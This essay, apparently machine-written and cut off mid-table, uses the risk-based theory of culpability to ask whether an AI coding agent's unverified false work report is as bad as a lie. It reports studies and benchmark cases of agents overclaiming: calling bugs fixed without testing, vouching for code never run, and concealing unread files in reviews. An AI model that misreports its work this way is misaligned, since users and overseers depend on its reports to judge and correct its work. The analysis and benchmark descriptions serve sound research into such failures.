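# Is an unverified false AI report as bad as a lie? The risk-based theory of culpability

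## The four mental states and one example report

Culpability is the blame a person deserves for an act, as distinct from the harm the act did. American criminal law mostly grades it by state of mind, so someone who meant to cause a death has committed a worse crime than someone who only risked causing it. The legal theorists Larry Alexander and Kimberly Kessler Ferzan began a different account in *The Essence of Culpability* (2009), a chapter of their book *Crime and Culpability*. Under their risk-based theory, blame depends only on the risks a person believed they were imposing on others and on their reasons for imposing them.

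AI agents are language models that carry out tasks on their own, such as editing code and running commands, and then report back. An agent might report that a job is done when it hasn't checked and thought failure was likely, and the report might turn out to be false. The theory bears on whether this is as bad as lying.

Coding agents often claim more than their work supports. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, annotated 435 work reports from real sessions between developers and coding agents and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37.24%). Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, counted final reports that claimed work the agent's own record shows it did not do. Their criterion requires no inference about intent, which is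 sensible for counting, but judging blame also requires knowing what the agent believed.

### The Model Penal Code's four categories

The usual terms for grading states of mind come from the *Model Penal Code*, a template statute that the American Law Institute issued in 1962. More than two-thirds of US states have adopted it in whole or in part. The Code has four categories of mental state, and a court applies them separately to each element of an offence. The elements that matter here are results, which the conduct brings about (such as a death), and circumstances, which are facts that already hold when the person acts (such as that the goods on offer are stolen).

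A person acts with purpose toward a result when they consciously aim to cause it, as when a man shoots his rival in order to kill him. A person acts with knowledge when they are practically certain that the result will follow, whether or not they want it. Someone who blows up an airliner for the insurance money may not want the crew to die, but is practically certain that they will.

Recklessness is consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk in a way that departs grossly from how a law-abiding person would act. In *Should the Model Penal Code's Mens Rea Provisions Be Amended?*, the legal scholar Kenneth Simons gives the example of a speeding driver who sees a pedestrian, thinks he can probably avoid him, and decides that the risk is worth taking. Negligence is failing to notice a substantial and unjustifiable risk that one should have noticed. For example, a new driver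 changes lanes without checking his blind spot or considering that a car might be there, and hits one.

The definitions are slightly different for circumstances. Being aware that a circumstance exists is enough for both knowledge and purpose, so the distinction between the two matters mainly for results.

The Code ranks the four in the order just given, with purpose the most culpable. Proof of a more culpable state satisfies a requirement for a less culpable one, so where an offence requires recklessness, proof of knowledge or purpose is also enough. In *Fitting the Model Penal Code into a Reasons-Responsiveness Picture of Culpability*, Antill calls this a weak ordering, in which each state brings at least as much liability as the next one down. Homicide is the standard illustration. A purposeful killing is murder, a reckless one is typically manslaughter, and a negligent one is the lesser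 crime of negligent homicide. The ordering is weak because adjacent states can bring equal liability. The Code grades both purposeful and knowing killings as murder, and does the same for a reckless killing if the recklessness shows extreme indifference to human life.

Simons interprets the ranking as applying only when all else is equal, which matters when one person has much worse motives than another. Alexander and Ferzan say the Code is far clearer than the common law was, but they argue that knowledge and purpose are only forms of conscious risk-taking.

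The Code also gives no percentages. Simons asks whether "practically certain" means close to 100%, or whether 80% might be enough. For "substantial" he considers a fixed threshold of, say, 5%, or one that falls as the harm gets more serious. On the second reading, a 1% risk of death might count, while a risk of injury would have to reach 10%. The drafters never clearly chose between these two readings of "substantial".

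### Lies and unverified reports

Philosophers have no agreed definition of lying either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional one: to lie is to make a statement you believe is false to another person, intending that person to believe it is true. Under this definition, the statement doesn't have to be false. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his interrogators that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery, though he believes the man is somewhere else. The prisoner has lied under this definition, even though the comrade happens to be in the cemetery and the guards arrest him there.

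Other philosophers think lying doesn't require an intention to deceive. They give the example of a witness who testifies untruthfully out of fear of the defendant and doesn't mean anyone to believe the testimony, but still seems to be lying. The two camps mostly agree that a lie is a statement the speaker believes is false but puts forward as true, which is enough for the comparison here.

An unverified report is a flat statement that something is so, made by a speaker who skipped an available check and didn't say so. "It's probably fixed" is hedged and "Fixed, not tested" discloses the skipped check, so neither qualifies. A statement made when no check was available doesn't qualify either. An unverified report may well be true, or at least well supported by other evidence. When Yang and colleagues labelled reports as faithful or unfaithful, they did not label a report unfaithful just because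 there was no test.

The boundary between the two is less clear than the definitions suggest, because belief comes in degrees. A credence is the probability a person assigns to a claim, from 0 to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two views on how low a speaker's credence in their own statement must be for it to count as a lie, and neither requires the speaker to be certain that it is false. Thomas Carson holds that it is enough for the speaker to think the statement is probably false. Seana Shiffrin holds that a speaker who is agnostic about a claim but asserts it without qualification also lies.

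In *Immoral lies and partial beliefs*, Marsili counts an assertion as a lie when the speaker is more confident that it is false than that it is true. In his example, Kermit tells Elmo that there are chocolate cookies in the jar, although his credence that there are is 0.25. This is a lie on Marsili's view, even though Kermit does not fully believe that there are none. In *Gradual Lies*, Jung (2026) uses no sharp threshold and measures the degree of a lie by the gap between how strongly the speaker asserts something and how strongly they believe it.

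If Carson or Marsili is right, an agent that says a job is done while thinking it probably failed has lied. The question is then whether its lie is as bad as one told by an agent that is certain the job failed. Marsili himself holds that presenting as true what one is certain is false is a more severe violation than presenting as true what one merely thinks is probably false. It is simpler to keep the word "lie" for speakers who are almost certain that what they say is false, and to leave open how close the doubtful speaker's statement comes to being as bad.

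### The payment bug

A user asks a coding agent to repair a fault in a payment system. The agent edits the code and reports, "The payment bug is fixed." In fact the bug is still there. A user who relies on the false report loses 100 units, which could be dollars or minutes of work. Running a test would have cost 2 units. Adding the words "not tested" would have cost almost nothing. Four versions of the agent send this same message:

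| Version | What the agent did | Its credence that the report is false | Nearest category in the Code, as to the falsity of the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | Tested the fix and saw it fail | 0.99 | Knowledge |
| U | Did not test; thinks failure likely | 0.70 | Recklessness |
| G | Did not test; thinks success likely | 0.10 | Recklessness, if a one-in-ten risk is substantial and unjustifiable |
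| N | Did not test; gave failure no thought | None formed | Negligence, if it should have noticed the risk |

L is the lie. Its credence is below 1 because tests are sometimes faulty. The other three are unverified reports, and the opening question is about U.

The last column is an analogy, since the agent isn't being prosecuted, and its entries are less certain than they look. The bug's continued presence is a circumstance, meaning a fact that already holds when the agent writes its message. L is aware that the bug is still there. U is aware only of a risk that it is, though under a separate rule in the Code, awareness of a high probability can count as knowledge of a fact. G is harder to classify because "substantial" is vague. A fixed threshold of 5% would include G, but a threshold that depends on the harm might not.

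The user's loss is a result, and the agents could be classified differently with respect to it. L might be nearly certain that the bug remains but doubt that the user will rely on the message before someone else tests the code. None of the four agents aims to cause the loss, so on these facts none acts with purpose toward it. An agent that wanted the payments to fail would be a different and worse case.

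Yang and colleagues describe a session close to the example. A user complained of missing-table errors in a database. The agent added calls meant to create the tables and said the change ensured they would exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent rechecked its routine only when challenged, and found that the routine discarded every chunk of database code because each chunk began with a comment. The agent had made the edit, but its claim of success was false. An agent could have written the same sentence while doubting the fix, while confident in it, or without considering failure, so the wording alone doesn't show whether the case belongs with U, G or N.

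### Three senses of "as bad"

Someone who asks whether U's report is as bad as L's may be asking how much harm the report does, how wrong the act is, or how blameworthy the agent is.

In all four versions, the user reads the same words, relies on them and loses 100 units, so the harm is the same whatever the agent believed. If the bug had vanished by luck, the user would have lost nothing in any version, but L would still have tried to convince the user that something it had seen fail was fixed.

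Wrongness concerns whether the act breaks a norm, and the answer depends on which norm. All four agents owed the user some support for an unqualified claim of success, and none had it. Under a norm of sincerity, L does badly, but G does not break the norm in the same way because it believes what it says. An act that breaks a norm can still be permissible overall. Marsili makes this point about lying, where the insincerity counts against the act but other considerations can outweigh it.

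Blameworthiness is an assessment of the agent. Antill retells the philosopher Peter Strawson's example of someone who is shoved. The shove may hurt just as much whether the other person was pushing him out of danger, wanted to hurt him, or wanted him out of the way and did not care whether it hurt. He resents the attitude behind the shove.

The risk-based theory is a theory of blameworthiness in this sense. In *Results don't Matter* (2011), Ferzan and Alexander argue that a person who chooses to risk harm to others for insufficient reasons is equally blameworthy for that choice whatever harm results. If they are right, the fact that L and U each caused the user to lose 100 units is no evidence that they deserve the same blame. A comparison has to start from what each believed when it sent the message.

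People do not separate the three senses so neatly in everyday moral judgment. Kupfer et al. (2026), in *Mental states*, review psychological research and find that people weigh an agent's state of mind and the outcome differently depending on whether they are judging wrongness, blame or punishment. The scheme above ties wrongness to norms, but ordinary judgments of wrongness depend heavily on states of mind. In experiments by the psychologist Fiery Cushman, people called an action wrong chiefly to the extent that the agent wanted harm and believed it would occur. Two people who disagree about whether U is "as bad" may therefore agree about its culpability and disagree about something else.

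### Whether an AI system can deserve blame

People disagree about whether blame applies to AI systems at all. The Code offers little help, since its definition of a person covers human beings and, where relevant, corporations and unincorporated associations. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) argues against assuming that AI systems are moral agents and against separating moral agency from responsibility. It discusses the opposing view of Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders, who hold that a digital agent can be morally accountable, and a proper target of some forms of censure, without being responsible in the way a person is. The paper replies that one might as well describe swatting a fly as holding the fly responsible.

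Part of the disagreement is over what "artificial moral agent" means. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) separates a substantial sense, which carries rights and responsibilities, from a looser sense borrowed from software engineering, in which questions of responsibility do not arise. A coding agent is clearly an agent in the looser sense. Other writers focus more on practice than on what an AI deserves. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) recommends finding ways to hold the AI or an associated party, such as its owner, accountable whenever the system could do significant harm.

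People do blame machines. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) reviews an experiment in which participants assigned fairly similar blame to a human, a group and an AI-driven robot. This is evidence about how people react, but it doesn't settle whether the robot deserved the blame.

We can compare L and U without deciding whether an AI system can deserve blame, by asking how much blame an agent with these beliefs and reasons would deserve for U if it deserved blame for L. A reader who thinks that no AI system deserves any blame can imagine a human programmer instead, with the same untested fix, doubts and message to the user.

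## How the theory reduces knowledge and purpose to conscious risk-taking

Alexander published a version of the theory on his own in *Insufficient concern* (2000), a *California Law Review* article that proposed a single account of criminal culpability to cover all the mental states. Alexander, Ferzan and Morse (2009), in *Crime and Culpability*, then worked out what the whole criminal law would look like if people received the punishment they deserve and no more. Alexander and Ferzan's second book, *Reflections on Crime and Culpability* (2018), kept the central claim and took up problems that the first had left open, such as failures to act and ignorance of what morality requires. In *A Reply to Our Critics* (2022), they explain that they chose "reflections" over "rethinking" because they weren't trying to revise their views, though they do reconsider one or two questions.

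The 2018 book is more careful about the theory's slogan, that culpability depends on "risks and reasons". It warns that the slogan can mislead, because the risks and reasons that count are the ones the actor believes exist. A person's culpability depends on the harms they believe their act might cause, and on the facts they believe exist that might justify the act, excuse it or make it worse.

### Recklessness as risk weighed against reasons

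Alexander and Ferzan replace the Code's definition of recklessness with two variables. Simons, in *Retributivism Refined—or Run Amok?*, his 2010 review of the first book, describes them as how likely the actor believes the harm is and the actor's reasons for imposing the risk. A person is reckless if the reasons do not justify the risk.

The theory uses the actor's own estimate of the probability. Alexander and Ferzan defend this with the case of a man who drops a bowling ball from a rooftop to measure gravity, believing that there are people below. His companion thinks the danger is greater than he does, the doorman thinks it is slightly smaller, and a window washer with a better view knows that the street is almost empty. Alexander and Ferzan say that it would be arbitrary to let any one of these observers set the "objective" risk, and that the man is reckless because of what he himself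 believes. Simons replies that they overlook an obvious candidate, the risk as a reasonable person in the man's position would see it. For the payment bug, an investigator following Alexander and Ferzan would ask what chance of failure the agent itself assigned to its fix. On Simons's alternative, the investigator would also ask what chance a reasonable agent with the same information would have assigned.

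Alexander and Ferzan also drop the requirement that the risk be substantial. In *The Essence of Culpability* they argue that whether a risk is substantial is not a separate question from whether it is justifiable. A driver taking a very sick passenger to hospital may be right to take a risk that would be indefensible on a pleasure trip, and even a tiny risk can be unjustifiable if the reason for it is bad enough. In their example, Frankie drives carefully towards the house of someone she intends to murder. Her driving endangers other people no more than anyone else's does, but nothing of value comes of the trip, so they conclude that the drive itself is reckless.

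Simons agrees that a fixed threshold is a mistake when the reason for taking the risk is especially bad, but he thinks the theory makes too many acts criminal. He imagines Franklin, who walks through a crowd only because he hopes someone will bump into him and get hurt. Under the theory, Franklin's walk is a crime. Simons suggests that consent limits such results. People accept very small risks from each other all the time, or would if asked, and this can make the risk permissible even when the actor gains little from it. The same could apply to work reports. A user might not want a coding agent to attach a warning to every claim it is 99.9% sure of, and the agent does not wrong that user by leaving the warning out.

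### Knowledge, purpose and several harms at once

Once recklessness requires no minimum level of risk, it also has no natural maximum short of certainty. Someone who thinks an act has a 30% chance of killing a person is taking a risk, and so is someone who thinks the chance is 99%. The Code puts the second person in a separate category, knowledge, but Alexander and Ferzan treat knowledge as the top end of the probability scale, where the actor is almost certain the harm will occur.

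Purpose belongs on the other scale, the scale of reasons. Someone who shoots a rival in order to kill him imposes a risk of death because he wants the man dead. This is ordinarily one of the worst reasons a person could have, so purpose usually sits at the bad end of the scale. But people sometimes aim at harm for a good reason, and the Code itself allows some purposeful harm in self-defence.

If an act endangers several things, such as one person's life and another's property, Alexander and Ferzan add up the risks the actor believes they are imposing. They call this "holistic", though Simons points out that "aggregate" is more accurate. A driver who runs a red light might think there is a small chance of injuring a pedestrian and a larger chance of denting a parked car. Both risks count, each in proportion to its probability and seriousness.

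Alexander and Ferzan use "insufficient concern" for all unjustified risk-taking, and they mostly mean it to describe a choice rather than a feeling. In one of their cases, Darla plays Russian roulette with Abe, of whom she is very fond, and kills him. She may be devastated, but her choice still shows insufficient concern because she had no adequate reason for putting his life at risk. Simons finds a few places where they use the phrase in the other sense, for instance when they say that a person who has had time to reflect shows insufficient concern "to a greater extent". He regards this as a significant qualification, since time to reflect is neither a risk nor a reason. On their main usage, applying the theory to a coding agent requires knowing its beliefs about the risk and its reasons for acting, but doesn't require showing that it is callous or feels anything.

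### The rule as an inequality

Alexander and Ferzan reduce the criminal law to one instruction. People should choose only acts whose risks to others, as they themselves estimate them, are low enough to be outweighed by the interests they are trying to advance, discounted by the chance of advancing them. In symbols, an act is culpable if

**p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + … > q₁b₁ + q₂b₂ + …**

- **p** is the probability, in the actor's own estimate, that the act will cause a particular harm.
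- **h** is how bad that harm would be.
- **q** is the probability, in the actor's own estimate, that the act will serve a particular interest, or that the facts behind a particular reason are true.
- **b** is how much that interest or reason counts in favour of the act. It is negative if the reason is itself a bad one, such as wanting someone to be hurt.

The numbered terms stand for the different harms and reasons. Knowledge is the case where p is close to 1. A purpose to harm usually makes b negative, which is why Frankie's and Franklin's acts are culpable even though p is tiny.

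In the payment bug example, the only harm is the user's loss of 100 units. Suppose the agent assumes the user will rely on its message. Version U, which did not test and thinks failure likely, has a credence of 0.70 that its report is false, so its perceived expected harm, the left side, is 0.70 × 100 = 70. The right side is the 2 units U saved by sending the flat report instead of testing. Since 70 is far more than 2, U's report is culpable. Version G, which did not test but thinks success likely, has a perceived expected harm of 0.10 × 100 = 10, so its report is also culpable, but less so. This result doesn't depend on whether a one-in-ten risk counts as "substantial". For L, which saw the fix fail, the perceived expected harm is 99.

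The test would no longer be worth running if the agent's credence in failure fell below 0.02, because the expected harm would then be less than 2 units. That would justify skipping the test, but not necessarily leaving out the words "not tested", which take almost no effort to include.

These calculations assume that the user is certain to rely on the report. An agent that thinks the chance is only 50% should multiply by that too, which makes U's perceived expected harm 0.70 × 0.50 × 100 = 35. Simons points out that people often get this kind of calculation wrong. He imagines a driver running a red light who thinks she has a 10% chance of hitting a pedestrian and a 20% chance of seriously injuring anyone she hits. The chance of a serious injury is therefore 2%, but she might add the figures and believe it is 30%. He expects Alexander and Ferzan to answer that only her final estimate matters,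 however she reached it. But she may never have combined the two figures, in which case there is no final estimate to judge her by. An agent could easily have a view about whether its fix works without having one about whether anyone will rely on its report.

The inequality resembles the Learned Hand formula for negligence, which the American judge of that name announced in 1947. Under that formula, a person should take a precaution if its burden is less than the probability of the injury multiplied by the size of the loss. The important difference is that Alexander and Ferzan use the actor's own estimate of the probability. An agent that sincerely but wrongly put the chance of failure at 0.01 would therefore perceive an expected harm of 1 unit, even if most fixes of that kind fail.

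### Who decides how much each thing counts

The risk is judged using the probabilities the actor believed in, but the actor doesn't decide how much the possible harms and his reasons count. A man who sincerely thinks that his own amusement matters more than a stranger's life is still culpable if he risks the stranger's life for fun. Alexander and Ferzan want someone else to do the weighing. For a criminal conviction, they also require that the actor departed grossly from what a reasonable, law-abiding person would have done. Someone whose reasons almost justified the risk would therefore be slightly culpable but not a criminal.

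Alexander and Ferzan excuse mistakes about facts because a person cannot choose, at the moment of acting, to notice what they have missed. Walen (2010), in *Crime, Culpability and Moral Luck*, objects that the same is true of mistakes about values. A cruel or selfish person may well believe they show others enough concern, and can't choose to drop that belief at that moment either. So if lack of control excuses mistakes about facts, it should also excuse mistakes about values.

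Alexander and Ferzan acknowledged this problem in a footnote to the first book, where they wrote that they could only assert their belief that people are culpable for misjudging how strong a justification is, but not for being mistaken about facts. They devoted a chapter of the second book to moral ignorance, and ended it by admitting that the challenge still stands and asking other theorists for help. The theory therefore holds an agent culpable if it puts the chance of failure at 0.70 and considers this acceptable, but not if it carelessly puts the chance at 0.01, and Alexander and Ferzan have not managed to explain why the two mistakes deserve such different treatment.

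### Why recklessness can be worse than knowledge

The main argument for the reduction is that how likely a person thinks harm is doesn't settle how much blame they deserve. Compare Darla with a man who sees a runaway trolley heading for five people and diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. The man is practically certain that someone will die, so in the Code's terms he causes that death knowingly. Darla is only reckless, because with one bullet in six chambers, the chance that Abe will die is about 17%. But most people would blame Darla far more, because she is playing a game and the man is saving five lives.

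A defender of the Code can accept all of this. The Code's ranking of mental states assumes that everything else is equal, and the Code has separate defences, such as choosing the lesser evil, for cases like the trolley. Alexander and Ferzan would rather include justifications, and some excuses, in the calculation. This matters in practice when a reason is good but not good enough, because a justification normally succeeds or fails as a whole, whereas in the calculation such a reason can reduce the blame without removing it.

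Suppose two people each risk a harm of 100 units. One is 99% sure that the harm will occur and has a reason worth 90 units, so the expected harm exceeds the reason by 9. The other thinks the chance is only 30% but is acting for a thrill worth 1 unit, so the excess is 29. If this excess measures culpability, the reckless person is about three times as culpable as the knowing one. Both acts are unjustified, so a defence of justification would not distinguish them. The Code's labels rank knowledge as more culpable than recklessness, but that ranking assumes equal reasons, and the reasons here are unequal.

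Under the Code, a reckless killing can count as murder if it shows extreme indifference. This rule gives the argument some support, because it treats recklessness as sometimes being as bad as knowledge or purpose. Alexander and Ferzan would explain extreme indifference using the same two variables, so no special rule would be necessary.

Simons calls the idea "powerful and elegant" but doubts that it would simplify the law much. Alexander and Ferzan propose that legislatures set weights for different interests and kinds of reason, and that judges use a sentencing table, so that juries don't have to compare offenders from scratch each time. One person might shoot at a victim, wanting him dead, while another fires into the air, believing there is only a small risk of killing anyone. Simons expects the proposal to reproduce something like the existing offences for these cases, attempted murder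 and reckless discharge of a firearm.

He also thinks that reasons vary too much in kind to be measured on one scale, and that knowledge and purpose sometimes differ from recklessness in more than degree. If he is right, the inequality leaves something out. The argument from Darla and the trolley would still hold, since it shows only that the actor's estimate of the probability is not enough to determine blame, which leaves open whether probability and reasons together are enough.

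### The courier who thinks there is a 1 percent chance

Alexander and Ferzan use the example of a drug courier to attack the legal doctrine of willful blindness, which treats some people as knowing a fact when they suspected it and deliberately avoided finding out. The courier thinks there is a 1 percent chance that his suitcase contains illegal drugs. He could easily look inside but doesn't, because he wants to stay in the gang and keep making illegal profits. Under the doctrine, he may count as knowing that he is carrying drugs. Alexander and Ferzan consider this absurd, since he thinks it 99 percent likely that he isn't.

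Simons is surprised by the attack because he thinks the doctrine does what the critics' own theory requires, which is to consider both the courier's reason for not looking and the probability he assigns to carrying drugs. In Simons's view, this courier sees only a 1 percent risk, but his bad reason for taking it plausibly makes him about as culpable as one who is 90 percent sure that he is carrying drugs. If he had taken the same risk out of friendship for someone he admired, he would be much less culpable than the knowing courier. Calling this courier "knowing" is then just a way of saying that he is as blameworthy as someone who knows.

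Simons is right that reasons can make up for a low probability, but in his example they would have to make up for a very large difference. If smuggling the drugs does 100 units of harm, the perceived expected harm is 1 unit for the courier at 1 percent and 90 units for the courier at 90 percent. If both men want the gang's profits, their reasons are the same and the 89-unit gap remains. The two are equally culpable only if the courier at 90 percent has much better reasons, and Simons does not say what his reasons are.

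The case also shows that using "knowledge" as a label for serious blame hides differences of degree. The doctrine either moves the courier up a full category or leaves him where he was, while the inequality allows any degree of blame in between. Simons anticipates the complaint that the doctrine oversimplifies, but answers that it is still a useful reminder that recklessness, though usually less culpable than knowledge, is sometimes just as bad.

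A coding agent can be in a similar position. Suppose U skipped the test because a failure would have forced it to admit that the job wasn't done. Under the theory, avoiding the test doesn't raise U's credence from 0.70 to 0.99, so its perceived expected harm is still 70. But its reason for not checking is worse than wanting to save 2 units of effort. U would be more culpable for that reason, and there would be no need to claim that it knew the bug was still there.

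### Outcomes, unnoticed risks and the last act

In one of Alexander and Ferzan's cases, Joe, John and Jake all get extremely drunk in a pub without giving up their car keys. Joe can't find his car and passes out in the car park. John drives home dangerously but hits no one. Jake drives into another car and kills the people in it. Alexander and Ferzan say that if getting drunk without giving up their keys was unjustifiably risky, all three are equally culpable for it. If John and Jake were by then too drunk to see their driving as risky, they are not culpable for anything they did afterwards.

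For Alexander and Ferzan, Jake and John deserve the same blame because blame doesn't depend on whether harm results. They write in the first book, in a line that Walen quotes, "Choice is a desert basis. Causation is not". People control which risks they take, but not what happens afterwards. Alexander and Ferzan support this with the case of twenty people who each fire a rifle at a victim to join a gang, knowing that only one rifle is loaded with a live round, but not whose. It would be strange to blame the person who had it more than the other nineteen. They also ask why unintended good luck doesn't reduce a person's blame if bad luck can increase it.

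Simons largely agrees with Alexander and Ferzan about outcomes, but Walen thinks people have to live with the results of their choices throughout their lives. When two people invest with equal care and only one makes a profit, the other can't demand a share. Walen adds that punishing people for the harm they caused shows victims that they count, and that a society could not police every unjustified risk. These last two points support harsher punishment for harmful acts better than they support greater blame for the people who commit them. The investment example is more relevant, but it concerns who should bear a loss, and a person can be answerable for a loss without having acted worse than someone luckier. If Alexander and Ferzan are right, U's report would have been just as culpable if the bug had disappeared by chance before anyone used the payment system.

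John and Jake's driving is excused because actors are not culpable for risks they don't notice. Alexander and Ferzan themselves supply the hardest case for this view. Sam and Ruth start running a bath for their small child as guests arrive for a dinner party. They go down to greet the guests, correctly believing that they have plenty of time to return, but become so absorbed in making a good impression that they forget the child, "with tragic consequences". Alexander and Ferzan say the parents are not culpable, because once the thought had left their minds, they had no power to bring it back. They also see no principled way to say what a reasonable person would have remembered. A reasonable person who knew only what Sam and Ruth had in mind would forget the child too, and if the standard is someone who knows everything relevant, then anyone who causes an accident has fallen short.

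Simons answers that a sensible position lies between these extremes, in which a reasonable person has the actor's beliefs, together with the powers of attention, inference and self-control that a community can fairly expect. He also changes the story so that Sam and Ruth remember the child but assure each other that they would hear a splash or a scream. Their conclusion is grossly unreasonable, and he supposes that it comes from their selfish preoccupation with their guests. The theory still has to excuse them, because they don't believe the child is in danger.

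*Negligence and Culpability*, a reply by the legal philosopher Mitchell Berman, separates blame from punishment, which the debate tends to treat as one question. A person might be blameworthy for a careless act, and fairly criticized by others, without deserving to be punished or to suffer for it. This matters for version N, which did not test and did not consider failure. Nobody is proposing to make a coding agent suffer, so an argument that punishing carelessness is unjust would leave open whether N deserves some blame. Alexander and Ferzan say that N deserves none for its report. But their position is less lenient than it sounds, because they also hold people culpable for acting with a vague awareness of danger, which they call opaque recklessness.

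They also allow blame for an earlier choice that led to the lapse. In one of their examples, a driver notices on the way home that his brakes are soft. He knows he will probably forget by morning, so he decides to write himself a note. If he then chooses not to write it, he may be reckless, because he has knowingly run the risk of forgetting and driving. If he fails to write it because he gets home to news that his father is deathly ill, he isn't reckless. Similarly, an AI agent might realise early in a long task that it is likely to lose track of an untested change. It could be culpable for deciding not to record the fact, even if it didn't think of the change when it wrote the final report.

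Joe is as culpable as the other two although he never drove, because the culpable act was getting drunk with his keys still in his pocket. After that, he no longer fully controlled whether he would drive. Alexander and Ferzan hold that people become culpable only when they release a risk. *The Locus of Culpability*, another chapter of the 2009 book, by Alexander, Ferzan and Morse, describes this as an act that creates an unjustifiable risk that the actor no longer fully controls. Lawyers call a similar rule for attempted crimes the "last act" test. By this standard, a gunman who has planned a killing and is pointing a gun at the victim's back has not yet attempted murder, because he can still decide not to fire. But if he thinks the gun might go off by accident, he is already culpable for imposing that smaller risk. Alexander and Ferzan argue that an intention alone is a poor basis for blame,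 because intentions are often conditional and the person may have only vague beliefs about the danger of acting on them.

Simons finds this the hardest of their positions to accept. Walen's counterexample is a man who chases his victim through a crowd with a gun, looking for a clear shot, and loses him. Because he never fired, the theory treats him much like a practical joker who runs through the crowd with a realistic toy to frighten people.

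The last act in making a report is sending it. Until then, the agent can run the test, add "not tested" or delete the claim. Skipping the test is therefore not yet culpable if the agent can still disclose that it did so and the untested code isn't already in use. Culpability depends on the agent's credence when it sends the message. If U had drafted its message at 0.70, then run the test, seen it fail and sent the same words, it would have become L. If an outside monitor stopped the agent from sending a claim it knew to be false, there would be no culpable report under the theory, as in Walen's gunman case. The disagreement over such cases doesn't affect L, U, G or N, since all four sent the message.

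## First step: establish what was reported and what was checked

A work report usually makes several claims, and they can be false in different ways. Before asking what an agent believed, an investigator needs to find out which claim was false and what the agent had done to support it.

### Claims about outcomes and claims about the agent's own acts

An agent that reports "The payment bug is fixed" is making a claim about the world, while "I ran the payment tests and they passed" is a claim about its own acts. The agent's transcript, which logs the commands it ran and the results it got back, is normally enough to establish whether it ran the tests, but often not whether the bug is gone.

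An agent that hasn't tested its fix but says the bug is fixed is gambling that the fix works. But if an agent says it ran tests when it ran none, that claim is false even if the fix works. If the agent has kept track of what it did, its credence that the claim is false should be close to 1, as L's was after it saw its fix fail.

Inventing a test result doesn't automatically make the agent as culpable as L under the risk-based theory. The false claim does the user 100 units of harm only if the bug is still there. Suppose U, which thinks failure is 70% likely, adds that the tests passed. If the user was certain to rely on the report anyway, the perceived expected harm is still 70. But an invented test result can make the user more likely to rely on the report. If "fixed" alone would persuade the user half the time and the test result would raise that to 90%, the perceived expected harm rises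 from 35 to 63.

A claim that the transcript contradicts may also be an honest mistake. In one session described by Yang and colleagues, an agent created four new to-do files and reported that the number pending had gone from 6 to 14. The directory listing showed 10. This looks like a counting error. An investigator should therefore check whether the record contradicts the claim and also ask how easily an agent could have made the mistake innocently.

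Some claims are about both the world and what the agent did. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, counts a final report as unsupported only if the builder's records contradict it. Six reports on newly created agents were unsupported, and four of them said that code worked or had passed verification when its final version had never been run. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, vouched for the output of a file that differed from every version the agent had run. The code might still have worked, but the agent had not seen it work. All nine unsupported reports in the creation and optimisation tasks claimed completion, and none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure was unsupported.

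An agent may also have run a real check that didn't support its claim. In another of Yang and colleagues' sessions, a rebuilt plugin passed a start-up test in 19 milliseconds, but the test used a mock client instead of the real services. The agent told the user that the plugin would start without hanging, and it hung on the next attempt. Yang and colleagues classified 339 disputed claims, and in 56 of them the agent had treated an intermediate result as proof that something worked. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) recorded separately whether coding agents ran tests, whether the last run passed and whether they claimed success. Agents that ran the project's own test suite had no fewer silent misses than agents that didn't. So a false report isn't necessarily an unverified one, and the investigator has to ask what the check could have shown.

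An unqualified claim that the work is done may also imply that the agent checked it. If the user asked for tests, or if everyone on the project tests a fix before calling it done, "The payment bug is fixed" suggests that the agent tested the fix. This implied claim is about the agent's own acts, and U's transcript contradicts it. But the implication depends on what the user could reasonably expect, so it is safer to record it separately from what the agent explicitly said.

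Most disputes in real sessions seem to be about outcomes. Overstated success accounted for 69.3% of Yang and colleagues' disputed claims, and misreports of whether, when or how the agent had acted for only 3.8%. These figures come from cases where a user challenged a claim and the agent admitted the problem. A user whose database still gives errors will notice that it isn't fixed, but may never find out that an agent skipped a file it claimed to have read, so misreported actions are probably more common than the figures suggest. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has the same limitation, since it covers 20,574 coding sessions but includes only problems that developers pushed back on. Agents misreported their own work in 22.58% of its 16,118 episodes, and this share grew over time.

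### OverclaimBench: did the agent read the files?

OverclaimBench, the test suite that Smyth and colleagues built, doesn't depend on users noticing anything. It gives an agent a collection of files to review and compares its account of the review with its transcript. There are five tasks:

- a security audit of a billing service (100 files)
- a review of a cloud infrastructure configuration (100 files)
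- a decision on whether a payments service is ready for release (221 files)
- a review of mathematical proofs (240 files)
- a plan for a software team's next block of work, based on its backlog (519 files)

Smyth and colleagues planted between one and four defects in each collection. In the prompts, they asked agents to say how they had scoped their review, and didn't pressure them to lie or hide anything. Every proprietary model could fit all of a task's files in its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. The eight proprietary models ran in their own companies' command-line tools, and four open-weight models, whose parameters are public, ran in Claude Code. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code tasks, leaving 1,140 runs.

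The test for having "touched" a file is very lenient. An agent gets credit for a whole file, even one of 500 lines, if any tool, including search, returns one line from it that appears in no other file. Reading done by subagents, helper agents that the main agent can assign part of the work, also counts.

If an agent touched every file, the run passes automatically. Otherwise a language model, Claude Opus 4.8, reads the agent's final reply and any saved report, along with a list of the files the agent did and didn't touch. The model then classifies the run as an admission, an omission or an overclaim. In an admission, the agent discloses that its review was incomplete. In an omission, the agent doesn't disclose the gap but doesn't explicitly claim a full reading either. In an overclaim, the agent says it read files in full when it never touched at least one of them, and it includes no qualification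 that would excuse the gap. Smyth and colleagues call omissions and overclaims together "misleading".

Agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs. That isn't dishonest in itself, since an agent can reasonably review a large collection by searching it selectively. But agents disclosed the gap in only about a fifth of the incomplete reviews.

| Coverage and report | Runs | Share of incomplete runs | Planted defects missed |
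|---|---|---|---|
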